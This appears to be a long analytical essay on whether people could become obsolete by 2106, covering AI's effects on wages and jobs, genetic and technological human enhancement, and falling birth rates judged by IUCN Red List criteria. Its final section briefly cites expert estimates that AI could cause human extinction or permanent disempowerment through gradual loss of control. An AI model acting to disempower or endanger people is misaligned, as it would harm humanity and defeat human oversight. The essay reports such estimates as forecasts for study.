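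Tabarrok's critics reply that AI can be copied. Raising and educating a worker takes about 20 years and, on one critic's rough figure, $300,000, while starting another copy of an AI takes perhaps 20 minutes. Wherever AI is even slightly better value than a person, its owner can add copies until there is no work left for people to do profitably. Engines weren't equally superior to horses at every task, since horses could graze, heal, breed and find their own way along a road, but engines still replaced most working horses.

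The critics are right that AI need not be a perfect substitute to replace people. But every copy needs chips and electricity, so even if copying ended the shortage of skilled AI workers, their time would not be free. Employers would still hire a person if that cost less than running another copy. In Restrepo's terms, the answer depends on *a* and the value of compute, and neither side can yet say what those will be for plumbing or nursing. Tabarrok accepts that high wages are not guaranteed. He worries most that robots of roughly human intelligence could replace many workers but add little to technological progress or total income, though he considers this possible but unlikely.

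The ownership he points to is the clearest difference between people and horses, but his argument applies to humanity as a whole, and most people own too little to live on. Someone without shares in AI companies would need to sell something to those who have them, or receive support from the state or charity. Barnett expects such support and is broadly optimistic about human welfare, though pessimistic about wages. But people who depended on this support could also lose political influence, as Kulveit and colleagues argue.

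### Jobs and pay in 2026

So far AI has not caused widespread job losses in the United States. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) concluded this in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* from the payroll company ADP's records up to June 2026. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 11 per cent since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, while employment in less exposed occupations had grown by about 10 per cent. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

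Employers seem to have hired fewer young people, with little sign that they dismissed more. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where AI mostly helps people work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at reproducing textbook knowledge, which is much of what new graduates offer, but not at reproducing what people learn from years of practice. If so, older workers are safe only until AI acquires that practical knowledge too, as Cotra expects.

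The researchers do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms or account for interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they account for education. Some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain.

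Base pay has changed little. If AI were already lowering the value of human work in general, pay should be falling across many occupations. But employers are often reluctant to cut pay, so a fall in demand for workers may first show up as fewer jobs for newcomers.

Labour's share of income has fallen much further, to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026) reports that this is the lowest since records began in 1947, down from 63.9 per cent in early 2000. On a different measure, pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) says the United States is on course for its first year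 below half since 1929. Tabarrok has blamed the apparent decline since the 1990s on figures that leave out benefits such as employers' health insurance, but the second measure includes benefits.

Most of the decline came before generative AI. A chart in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows that the share had mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010, and ChatGPT was only released in late 2022. AI may have contributed to the latest fall, but the figures cannot separate its effect from that of other changes, such as rising profits in industries with little competition. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr says in Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) that there has been "relatively little displacement" of workers so far, though he warns that AI could start to displace them at scale.

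A falling labour share is also weak evidence about whether people will be able to live on their pay. If labour's share kept falling at its average rate since 2000, it would be about 19 per cent in 2106. If output per hour also grew by 2 per cent a year, it would be nearly five times as high as now, and hourly pay would still be about 75 per cent higher. Restrepo and Barnett both expect labour's share to collapse, so a further fall would not show which of them is right about wages.

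### Evidence that would settle the matter

The best test would be to study an occupation in which machines could do every task, including the physical ones, as well as people. If Restrepo is right, workers' hourly pay should settle near the cost of having a machine do an hour of the same work. Researchers would also need to follow the people who left the occupation. Tabarrok's view would gain support if most of them found other work within a few years at similar or better pay, and kept doing so as AI spread to more occupations. If each move left them worse off, their experience would look more like that of horses after 1910.

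Prices of land, energy and minerals would help to test Barnett's argument. If AI companies bid up these prices until the owners of the resources received 20 or 30 per cent of national income, the economy would be close to the example in which wages fall to a quarter. If the owners' share stayed small while AI multiplied effective labour many times over, Barnett's wage crash would probably be a long way off. Investment figures could test Trammell's other concern by showing whether firms were still buying equipment for people to use or only machines that work alone.

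All these measures need to be compared with the cost of living, because the average wage can be high while some people earn too little to live on. If food, shelter and other necessities cost $8,000 a year, someone who works 2,000 hours a year needs to earn $4 an hour. If a machine could do that person's best-paid work for $3 an hour, no employer would have a financial reason to pay them enough to live on, however high the average wage was. If the machine cost $30 an hour, the person could still earn a living, even though the machine could do everything they did.

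## Could biotechnology or nanotechnology change humans in time?

Restrepo and Barnett compare machines with people roughly as they are today. If technology made people far more capable, people might keep earning a living alongside the machines, or those who were altered might replace everyone else. For either to happen by 2106, somebody has to invent the technology, show that it is safe and supply it to a large part of the world. If it works only on embryos, the children will then need about twenty years to grow up.

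### Choosing the best of ten embryos

Companies already sell one form of genetic enhancement, embryo selection. A couple creates several embryos through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a laboratory reads each embryo's DNA, and the parents choose the one with the best predicted traits to implant. Thousands of genetic variants affect traits such as height and intelligence, so the prediction is a polygenic score, a sum of the variants weighted by how strongly each is linked to the trait.

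The expected gain over an embryo picked at random is about

E(n) × r × s/√2

*n* is the number of embryos, and E(n) is the expected value of the highest of *n* draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. E(n) is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. The score's accuracy, *r*, is its correlation with the trait, and *s* is the trait's standard deviation, which is 15 points for IQ. The formula divides by √2 because siblings' scores have half the variance of unrelated people's scores.

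With ten embryos, the gain in IQ is 16.3 × *r* points, and published estimates differ mainly in the value of *r*. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) used a score that explained 4.3 per cent of the variation in IQ among a group of young Greek men. That makes *r* the square root of 0.043, or about 0.21, so the formula gives a gain of 3.4 points. The gain in their simulations was about 3 points.

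The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimates that even the best possible score of this kind would explain only 14 per cent of the variation, which gives an *r* of 0.37 and a gain of 6 points. For comparison, when people retake an IQ test after a month, their results differ by 8 points on average. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated a gain of 11.5 points in 2014, according to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), but their estimate requires an *r* of about 0.71.

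The company Herasight sells an IQ predictor worth 6 to 9 points, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, which is at or above The Infinitesimal's ceiling. The disagreement may be partly about measurement. Large genetic studies often use tests that take only a few minutes, and the noise in their results makes any genetic predictor look less accurate than it is. Correcting for the noise raises *r*, but the size of the correction is an estimate.

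More embryos would not help much. E(n) is 3.24 for a thousand embryos, so going from ten to a thousand only about doubles the gain. Karavani and colleagues, using an approximation, estimated a 1.7-fold increase. Most couples have far fewer than ten embryos. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* covers 310 IVF cycles with unusually good prospects, and even those produced fewer than six embryos each.

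The result for any one child is also very uncertain. In one of Karavani and colleagues' more optimistic cases, average parents who choose the best of ten embryos can expect a child with an IQ of 106, but the 95 per cent range runs from 88 to 125. About a quarter of such children would be below average.

Few people have used the method. NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) reported in May that screening can cost up to $50,000, not including IVF, and had led to dozens or possibly hundreds of births. ASRM (2025), the American professional society for reproductive medicine, concluded that polygenic screening was not ready for clinical use, even to reduce the risk of disease. British law allows embryo screening only for serious diseases.

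If a whole generation gained 6 points, roughly three times as many people would have an IQ above 145. That could matter a lot for science, but these people would still be within the present human range. Even a perfect score, with an *r* of 1, would add only 16 points. Embryo selection can therefore work within a lifetime without AI doing the research, but one round would not produce posthumans. Researchers could check the 6-point gain by testing the selected children at about age ten to see if they outscore their unselected siblings by the predicted margin.

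### Repeating the selection with lab-made eggs

Shulman and Bostrom thought that selection alone would have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over fifty years, in the words of the abstract that Radio Bostrom reproduces. They expected much larger ones if scientists could make eggs and sperm from stem cells, because laboratories could then fit several generations of selection into a few years:

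1. Select the embryos with the highest scores.
2. Turn stem cells from those embryos into eggs and sperm, which might take six months or less.
3. Combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the changes are large enough, then implant an embryo.

If each round added 6 points, five rounds would add 30 points in two and a half years. Later rounds would probably add less, because selection uses up genetic variation and a score based on ordinary genomes may be less accurate for very unusual ones. Avoiding inbreeding would take many donors, so the children would be less closely related to the parents who raised them, and some parents would refuse for that reason alone.

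Making the eggs is the main obstacle. Katsuhiko Hayashi and colleagues produced healthy mice from lab-made eggs in 2016, and in 2025 Hayashi guessed that lab-made human eggs and sperm were about seven years away. In September 2025, a team at Oregon Health & Science University reported putting the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs and getting the eggs to discard about half the chromosomes. About 9 per cent of the fertilised eggs developed for six days, and these embryos had the wrong chromosomes. The method also uses up a donated egg for each egg it makes, so it would not supply eggs in bulk.

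Ordinary laboratory work could plausibly solve these problems by the 2040s, which would leave time for a first generation to grow up before 2106. The most convincing evidence would be healthy monkeys born after several rounds of selection, with the traits their scores predicted. A single healthy human baby from a lab-made egg would show only that step 2 can work.

### Editing many genes at once

Selection is limited to variants the parents (or donors) have, whereas editing could introduce others. In *Heritable polygenic editing*, Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) think that editing tens or hundreds of variants in an embryo might become technically possible within about 30 years. They calculate that changing ten variants could cut the lifetime risk of Alzheimer's disease from 5 per cent to under 0.6 per cent. For some traits, they expect editing to produce people many standard deviations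 from today's average.

Their figures also allow a rough estimate for intelligence. A typical variant shifts a trait by at most about 1 per cent of its standard deviation, which for IQ is about 0.15 points. An embryo has two copies of most genes, so changing five variants in both copies would add at most 1.5 points. Changing a hundred might add 30 points, if the embryo started with two copies of the less favourable version of each and the effects added up.

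In June, The New York Times (2026) reported that Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University had edited two genes in the same human embryo. In 2020, Egli had tried the older CRISPR method, which cuts through the DNA. The repair failed in about half of the embryos, and some lost a whole chromosome. This time his team used base editing, which changes single genetic letters, and found no damage on that scale. However, some embryos became mosaics, with the edit in only some of their cells. Egli thinks it may be possible to combine three to five edits, but he expects a limit because each extra edit raises the risk of failure.

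Five edits would affect intelligence less than choosing among ten embryos would. A method used in pigs might offer a way past the limit. The company eGenesis has bred pigs with 69 edits so that surgeons can transplant their kidneys into people. Its scientists edited cells in a dish, kept the ones in which the edits had worked, and cloned them. Most countries that regulate human cloning forbid it, but lab-made eggs would allow something similar. Scientists could edit stem cells, check them, and then turn them into eggs. Progress on lab-made eggs could therefore speed up editing as well.

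Scientists would still have to know which variants to change. Most variants linked to a trait are only near the ones that affect it, and editing the wrong one does nothing or causes harm. In Visscher and colleagues' model, ten edits reduce the risk of heart disease about 32-fold, but if the two most important variants are misidentified, the reduction is less than tenfold. Many variants also affect several traits. A reply in *Nature*, *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), argued that the technology carries considerable risk for uncertain benefits.

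In *Towards Realism about Genetic Enhancement*, Schaefer adds that progress would be slow even with better laboratory tools, because nobody can tell whether an edit has improved an adult trait until the edited children grow up. If each version waited for results from the last, there would be time for only three or four by 2106. Schaefer expects enhancements in our lifetimes to be small changes to single genes, and even those may involve trade-offs. For example, in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited embryos to make them resistant to HIV, but the change may also make people more vulnerable to West Nile virus.

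The argument is strong for edits that create combinations no human has ever had, but weaker for combinations that already occur in some healthy people, because researchers can study those people now. Parents might also refuse to wait, as customers of the screening companies have. Schaefer thinks public opposition could prevent even small enhancements, but opinion varies between countries. In one international survey that Visscher and colleagues cite, 64 per cent of Indian respondents favoured editing embryos for intelligence.

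Stein (2026) reported in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that Origin Genomics, a New York startup, wants to show that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Even if it shows this for one gene, most of the problems of changing a hundred would remain. If Visscher and colleagues' estimate of 30 years is right, the first heavily edited children could be adults by about 2075, even without AI doing the research. Healthy primates with dozens of edits in every cell and the predicted changes in their traits would be good evidence that this is possible.

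### Waiting for the children to grow up

Suppose that all these problems are solved unusually early, and that from 2035 half of all babies are enhanced. The UN estimates that about 132 million babies were born in 2024. If births stay at about 130 million a year, 65 million enhanced children would be born each year, and by 2075 about 1.3 billion of them would be 20 or older. The UN projected in 2024 that the world would have roughly 7.7 billion people aged 20 or over in 2075, so about 17 per cent of adults would be enhanced.

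By 2106 their share would be about 40 per cent, allowing for deaths and a slow fall in births. Even if every baby born from 2035 on were enhanced, about a fifth of adults in 2106 would be unenhanced, all of them over 70.

These assumptions are very generous. Every enhanced child would have to be conceived in a laboratory, and the geneticist Fyodor Urnov told the New York Times that doctors had carried out IVF about 15 million times since 1978. Clinics would have to carry out more than four times that many procedures every year, even if every attempt succeeded. Visscher and colleagues expect editing to have little effect on whole populations as long as most people conceive naturally.

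If enhancement were powerful enough, a minority of 1.3 billion enhanced people could still take over the leading role, since relatively few people run governments, large companies and laboratories. But the oldest of them would be only 40 in 2075, and if enhancements kept improving, as Sparrow's argument assumes, the youngest people would be the most capable.

Genetic enhancement could therefore change who leads the world by 2106, but it could hardly replace the unenhanced majority much before then. Any faster method of enhancement would have to work on adults.

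### Treatments and implants for adults

Doctors can already edit genes in living patients. American regulators approved a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease in 2023, and in 2025 doctors treated a baby's potentially fatal liver disorder with base editors designed for his mutation. Visscher and colleagues think this kind of editing could make embryo editing unnecessary for some diseases, and adults could decide about it for themselves.

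Raising intelligence would be much harder. The treatment would have to reach billions of brain cells and change many genes in each. Many of the relevant variants probably act while the brain is developing, so changing them at 40 might do very little. A large, lasting gain in healthy adult monkeys would show that treatment can still work in adulthood, but nobody has reported one. Without that evidence, there is no sound basis for predicting when it could work in humans.

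Brain implants connect neurons to a computer and require no genetic changes. Their main use so far has been to restore lost abilities. In 2023 a team at the University of California, San Francisco reported that a woman who could not speak after a stroke had produced 78 words a minute through an implant, about half the speed of ordinary conversation. Neuralink, the best-known company in the field, said in September 2025 that 12 people had received its implant, which records from about a thousand electrodes.

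Some evidence suggests that implants can also improve abilities. In 2018, researchers at Wake Forest University and the University of Southern California recorded patterns of brain activity when epilepsy patients remembered something correctly, then stimulated the same region with those patterns. The patients' short-term memory improved by about a third. But they had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, and many had poor memories to begin with.

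In 2011, the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that rate, implants would go from a thousand electrodes in 2024 to a million in about 2094, still far fewer than the brain's 86 billion neurons. Better software might get more information from each electrode, and a new kind of sensor could speed up progress.

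Healthy people also have little to gain from an implant that only matches what they can do with their eyes, hands and voice. A good test would compare how well healthy volunteers with implants and equally skilled volunteers with screens do valuable work using the same AI system. If the implant helped only by sending questions to the AI faster, employers might prefer to use the AI without the person. Implants could start to change healthy people within a lifetime even without AI doing the research, but at the past rate of progress this would happen near the end of that lifetime.

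### Molecular manufacturing

Kurzweil's microscopic robots would avoid the limits of electrodes, but only if engineers can build them. The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea of such machines in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and gave detailed designs in *Nanosystems* (1992). He imagined an assembler of about a billion atoms that could place a million atoms a second and so copy itself in about 17 minutes. In ten hours, 36 doublings would turn one assembler into more than 68 billion.

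Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers, machines that would build things by placing individual atoms, were impossible. To control a chemical reaction, an assembler would have to hold the atom it was placing and all the atoms around it. Its "fingers" would be made of atoms too, so they would be too fat to fit into the space, and the atoms they held would stick to them.

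Drexler replied that assemblers would not need fingers, because they would position reactive molecules so that ordinary chemistry joined them, as ribosomes do. Smalley answered in 2003 that ribosomes work in water and make only the materials of living things. He argued that assemblers that needed water could not make silicon chips or steel, and that Drexler would have to explain what chemistry they could use without it. Drexler pointed to his designs for machines that would work in a vacuum.

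Ribosomes show that the problem of fingers does not rule out every molecular machine. Smalley's second objection is stronger, because the existence of ribosomes is not evidence that a machine could build diamond or a computer in a vacuum. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict such systems' speed, error rate or range of reactions. The dispute remains open, and only experiments can settle it.

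Some of the components exist. IBM researchers spelled their company's name with 35 xenon atoms in 1989, and in 2003 a group in Osaka removed and replaced single silicon atoms using only mechanical force. In 2013 chemists at the University of Manchester built a molecule that moves along a track and joins amino acids in a set order. It took about 12 hours to add each amino acid, whereas a ribosome adds 15 to 20 a second. Other laboratories fold DNA into hinges and rotors, and design proteins that do not occur in nature.

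By late 2026, forty years after Drexler's book, nobody had reported building a general-purpose assembler, let alone one that could copy itself. Without a working prototype there is no trend to extrapolate, so any date is a guess. The first strong sign of one coming would be a machine that placed thousands of atoms in a planned three-dimensional structure without a person correcting it. If that structure were a working part for another such machine, self-copying would start to look realistic.

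Forecasts that include nanotechnology within decades usually rely on superintelligent AI to invent it, as Cotra's forecast of microscopic machines does. In that case, machines would already have superseded people in science, and nanotechnology could at most help people catch up.

### Brain emulation

Emulation would avoid the wait for children to grow up, because each emulation would start as an adult. Progress on scanning brains, modelling them and running the models has been uneven.

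Scientists published the first complete wiring diagram of a nervous system, that of a roundworm with 302 neurons, in 1986. The first for an adult fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons, followed in 2024. The number of neurons mapped therefore doubled about every 4.3 years. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's, or just over 19 more doublings, so at the same pace the first human wiring diagram would arrive in about 2107. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, but they suggest that mapping a human brain within the lifetime of someone born in 2026 would require somewhat faster progress than in the past.

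Researchers have so far mapped only small pieces of larger brains. In 2024 a team from Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, less than a millionth of a whole brain. The map took up 1.4 million gigabytes.

The cost of mapping neurons has fallen quickly. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues estimate in their 2025 report on brain emulation that mapping the worm cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent work on young zebrafish cost about $214. At that rate, mapping a human brain would cost about $18 trillion. The cost per neuron would have to fall to about one cent to bring the total below $1 billion. Much of the expense comes from people correcting the software that traces each neuron through the images, so better AI could reduce it greatly even if AI doesn't do the research itself.

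The wiring diagram alone is not enough to build a complete model of a brain. It does not directly show how strongly each connection acts, how chemicals such as dopamine alter that strength, or how it changes with learning. Scientists have had the worm's diagram for forty years and still cannot fully reproduce the animal's behaviour. They have had more success with the fly. In 2024 researchers built a simple model from the fly's wiring diagram that correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming in most of the cases they tested. But the model could not learn, and an emulated person would need to form new memories to be a good replacement for the original.

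Computers can already run very large brain models, so the main obstacles are scanning and modelling. In 2025 a team used Japan's Fugaku supercomputer to simulate a mouse's whole cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons. A group at Fudan University in Shanghai had earlier run a much simpler model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain. Both groups filled in most of the wiring from averages and general rules, so neither model was a copy of a particular animal or person.

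In a 2025 essay, Maximilian Schons guessed that a convincing mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion in the 2030s, and that a human one might follow by the late 2040s for tens of billions. That is much earlier than the simple trend in wiring diagrams implies, and he assumes that emulations of smaller brains succeed first and that funding is generous. If he is right, emulation could arrive within a generation without AI doing the research. But on Cotra's forecast, AI would already be able to run the economy by then, and employers might have little use for emulated people.

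A test on mice could show whether the method works. Researchers would teach a mouse the way through a maze, scan its brain, and run the emulation in a virtual copy of the maze. If the emulation followed the learned route, and an emulation of an untrained mouse did not, the scan would have captured the memory of that route. The same result with a skill that took months to learn would make a human emulation by 2106 look likely.

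## Would the human population decline?

If the prediction means that the human population will decline, it could come true without new technology. Birth rates have been falling for decades, and in more than half of countries they are already too low to sustain the population without immigration. Whether there will be far fewer people by 2106 depends on how fast the population falls, and conservation biologists have a standard way to judge the rate of decline in other species.

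### The Red List test

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the Red List of threatened species. Its *Summary of the Five Criteria (A-E)* gives five ways for a species to qualify as threatened, the first of which is a large fall in the number of individuals able to reproduce. Assessors measure the fall over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer, and can look up to 100 years ahead. Human parents are on average about 27 when their children are born, so three generations take about 81 years, almost exactly the lifetime considered here.

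The table shows the thresholds for a projected fall and the steady yearly decline that would reach each one in 81 years. The last column is calculated from the 8.2 billion people alive in 2024, using total population as a rough stand-in for the number of people able to reproduce.

| Category | Fall over three generations | Fall per year | People left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 30% | 0.4% | 5.7 billion |
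| Endangered | 50% | 0.9% | 4.1 billion |
| Critically Endangered | 80% | 2.0% | 1.6 billion |

*Homo sapiens* (IUCN Red List, 2008) classes humans as Least Concern because they are widespread, adaptable and increasing, and no major threat is reducing their total numbers.

### How many people in 2100

The main forecasts agree that the population will peak this century, but differ about when.

*World Population Prospects 2024* (United Nations, 2024) is the usual reference for population forecasts. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) forecast an earlier and lower peak, as summarised in Axios' *Human population projected to shrink at end of century* (2020). In *Terra Incognita*, the economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) expect the peak even earlier. The Chinese outlet Red Star News (红星新闻, 2026) reported their forecast as 9 billion people in 2056. Fertility here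 means the average number of children a woman would have at current birth rates.

| Forecast | Peak | Population in 2100 | Fertility by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | 10.3 billion, mid-2080s | 10.2 billion | 1.84 |
| IHME | 9.7 billion, 2064 | 8.8 billion | 1.66 |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick | 9 billion, 2056 | Below 9 billion | About 1 to 1.8, depending on the region |

*Update of the human core of the SSPs*, from IIASA, a research institute near Vienna, projects 9.88 billion people in 2100, close to the UN's projection.

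The UN and IHME forecast more people in 2100 than there are now, which would keep humans off the threatened list. Under Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's forecast, humans could qualify for it. The population would have to shrink by 0.9 per cent a year to fall from 9 billion in 2056 to the Vulnerable threshold by about 2105. A world fertility rate of about 1.65 eventually produces that rate of decline, but a population that has only just peaked shrinks more slowly at first, so fertility would probably have to be lower than that.

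Much of the disagreement is about countries where fertility is already low. The UN assumes that fertility will rebound slightly in most of them. Fernández-Villaverde thinks this "does not make a lot of sense", according to AEI's *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Think*. A machine-learning forecast, *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026), also projects a small average rise in the 44 populations that start below 1.5 births per woman, but it projects that all 44 will still be below 1.5 in 2038, while the UN projects this for only 35.

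In 2013 the UN put the chance that the world population would stop growing this century at about 30 per cent, and by 2024 it had raised that to 80 per cent. Because the estimate changed so much in eleven years, it could change again before 2106, in either direction.

### What 1.5 children per woman would do

A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself where few children die, and slightly more where child mortality is higher. Because of this difference, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick say humanity is probably already below replacement, even though world fertility is about 2.2.

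If fertility is 1.5 children per woman and the replacement level is 2.1, each generation is about 71 per cent as large as the one before (1.5 ÷ 2.1). After three generations, births fall to about 36 per cent of the starting number (0.71 × 0.71 × 0.71).

The population falls less than births do, because people born earlier are still alive. Suppose everyone lives to 81 and 100 people were born in each of the last three generations, so 300 are alive. Fertility then drops to 1.5. Three generations later, there are 71 old people, 51 middle-aged people and 36 young people. The population has fallen by 47 per cent, to about 159, and the middle generation, which does most of the child-rearing, has shrunk by 49 per cent. By either measure, the species would be Vulnerable and very nearly Endangered.

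The real world is further from that point because its population is young. The UN expects the number of women aged 15 to 49 to rise from nearly 2.0 billion in 2024 to about 2.2 billion in the late 2050s, which would help offset a fall in the number of children each woman has.

*Human Extinction* (Swanson and Tayman, 2025) shows that a very large fall in population requires extreme assumptions. The number of small children per adult of childbearing age fell by 7.5 per cent between 2019 and 2024, and the paper assumes that it keeps falling by 7.5 per cent every five years. The population would then be about 7.6 billion in 2074 and 2.8 billion in 2124, and humans would be extinct by 2394. Interpolating linearly between the first two figures gives about 4.5 billion in 2106, which would make humans Vulnerable. But if fertility fell in step with the ratio of children to adults, it would be about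 0.65 children per woman worldwide by 2104, lower than South Korea's rate in 2024, which was the lowest of any large country.

They also calculated that if nobody had been born after 2024, about 480 million people would still be alive in 2104. Low fertility alone therefore can't cause extinction within a lifetime.

### The case for a lasting decline

The palaeontologist Henry Gee predicts that humans will be extinct within 10,000 years. In *The life and death of the human species*, he expects the population to peak at 10 or 11 billion in the 2060s, then fall to perhaps 8 billion by 2100 and 1 billion by 2300. He blames falling fertility, climate change, overuse of resources, and a lack of genetic variety that leaves people susceptible to disease. By his figures, there would be about as many people in 2100 as today, so the decline he predicts would not put humans on the Red List by then.

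Some of his reasons are weak. He says the world economy has barely grown for 25 years, but it has roughly doubled. He also thinks that by 2300 there would be too few technically educated people to colonise space. However, the United States reached the Moon with a population of about 200 million, a fifth of his figure for the world.

The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears make a more careful argument from birth records in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (2026). They look at how many children women have had by the end of their childbearing years. Annual rates can mislead because they dip when women postpone having children and recover when those children are born. Lifetime fertility has at some point fallen below 1.9 in 24 countries, and it has not since returned to 2.1 in any of them.

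Governments have tried to raise fertility. Romania banned abortion and made modern contraception almost impossible to get. *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (2026), an account of Geruso and Spears's article, notes that this raised the annual fertility rate only briefly and did not change how many children women had over their lives. Childlessness accounts for only 37 per cent of the fall in fertility between women born in 1956 and those born in 1976 in the mostly rich countries with good records. The rest comes from parents having smaller families.

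Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick add that poor countries may not make up the difference. They studied 236 countries and territories and found that the local trend was downwards in 219 and levelling off in none. They tentatively suggest that this is because modern life makes a third child expensive and makes it easier to have no children. A modest change in behaviour can then have a large effect, because people can't have a fraction of a child. If half of all women had one child fewer, fertility would fall from 1.8 to 1.3 children per woman.

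The largest effects would come after 2106. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2024) uses the UN's projections until 2100 and then lets world fertility settle at various levels. At 1.2 children per woman, the population falls below 1 billion in 2340, and at 1.5 it does so only 25 years later. If fertility started to return to replacement in 2125, the population would settle at about 8 billion, but if the return started in 2175, it could settle at between 2 and 4 billion. In scenarios without a recovery, about four fifths of all the people who will ever live would already have been born, a proportion that also matters to the philosophical argument from birth rank.

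### Reasons to doubt it

Geruso and Spears rely on a short record. No country has had low fertility for more than a few generations, and the 24 countries aren't independent cases, because they went through many of the same changes at about the same time. The record is good evidence about the next few decades, when most children will be born to women who are already alive or soon will be, but much weaker evidence about the 2090s.

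Groups that have many children could also become a larger share of the population. Suppose that 1 per cent of people belong to communities with four children per woman, everyone else has 1.5, and nobody leaves or joins. The communities would account for 16 per cent of all births after three generations and 78 per cent after six, when total births would be rising again. In practice, many children of large families leave such communities or have small families themselves. Spears and colleagues cite research finding that the tendency of fertility to run in families is too weak to raise the overall rate by much. Even in the hypothetical example, most of the recovery would come after 2106.

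### Fewer people, or less need for them

A smaller population could make each person more necessary. When a country has many pensioners and few workers, employers compete for nurses, builders and drivers, and young people's work becomes more valuable. A falling population would therefore be poor evidence of obsolescence unless something else was doing the work. Conversely, the population could reach the UN's forecast of 10.2 billion in 2100 even if AI had by then been able to run the economy without people for sixty years.

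The decline of horses is a misleading guide to what would happen to the human population. Horse numbers collapsed after engines replaced them because their owners stopped breeding them. People decide for themselves whether to have children, and many would want children even if no one needed more workers.

Population decline could still help make people obsolete by giving firms a reason to automate. In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), Restrepo and the economist Daron Acemoglu found that countries whose workforces were ageing faster adopted more industrial robots. The UN recommends automation to countries with shrinking populations. If they take that advice, machines could become the larger workforce without anyone losing a job, because nobody would replace the workers who retired.

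### Whether automation would change the birth rate

Automation could lower fertility by making jobs less secure, and AI companions might compete with human partners. It could also raise fertility by giving people more free time, cheaper goods and help with childcare. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick say AI could change their whole forecast.

The evidence so far comes from studies of industrial robots, which have found small or mixed effects on births. Massimo Anelli, Osea Giuntella and Luca Stella compared parts of the United States with different exposure to robots. In areas with greater exposure, births within marriage fell, births outside it rose, and the overall rate did not change. Anna Matysiak and colleagues found that robots tended to reduce fertility in European regions that were heavily industrial or less educated, but might have raised it in prosperous, well-educated ones.

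Neither study can show what would happen if nearly everyone stopped working, but lottery wins give a hint about the effects of income without work. In Sweden, David Cesarini and colleagues found that men who won large prizes had more children afterwards, but women who won did not. The men were also more likely to marry, which suggests that the money made them more attractive as partners. If so, paying everyone the same amount might have little effect, because it would not make any man richer than his rivals.

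### Counting digital minds

People could also become a minority without their numbers falling. By Restrepo's figures, the world's computers could match the combined processing power of all human brains in the late 2050s or the 2060s, when the human population might be near its peak.

That is an estimate of computing power, and it is not clear how to convert it into a number of minds. A million copies of one model could count as a million workers, but perhaps as only one point of view. Forecasts of digital minds in the stricter sense, meaning computer systems with experiences of their own, are mostly guesses. In a 2025 survey by Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad, the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that such a system would exist by 2050. Obsolescence depends more on the number of capable workers than on the number of conscious systems.

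### Extinction

Geruso and Spears (2023) point out that a small population is more vulnerable to threats that a larger one would survive, but no forecast shows the population becoming that small by 2106. Extinction within a lifetime would require a catastrophe that killed billions of people, which the demographic forecasts exclude.

Estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38 per cent. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5 per cent and a mean of about 14 per cent for the next 100 years, but the question covered both extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

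In September 2026, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported a higher figure from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. His personal estimate was more than 10 per cent within a decade, though he considered current models low-risk. Critch's estimate for gradual loss of control ending in extinction is higher still, at 50 per cent.

The Red List also classifies species by their chance of extinction. A species is Vulnerable if that chance is at least 10 per cent within 100 years, and Critically Endangered if it is at least 50 per cent within three generations. Hubinger's estimate would make humans at least Vulnerable and Critch's might make them Critically Endangered, while the superforecasters' would leave them at Least Concern. But the IUCN requires a quantitative analysis, usually a model built from data on a species' births, deaths and habitat. Nobody has comparable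 data on superintelligence, so an assessor could not use any of these estimates.

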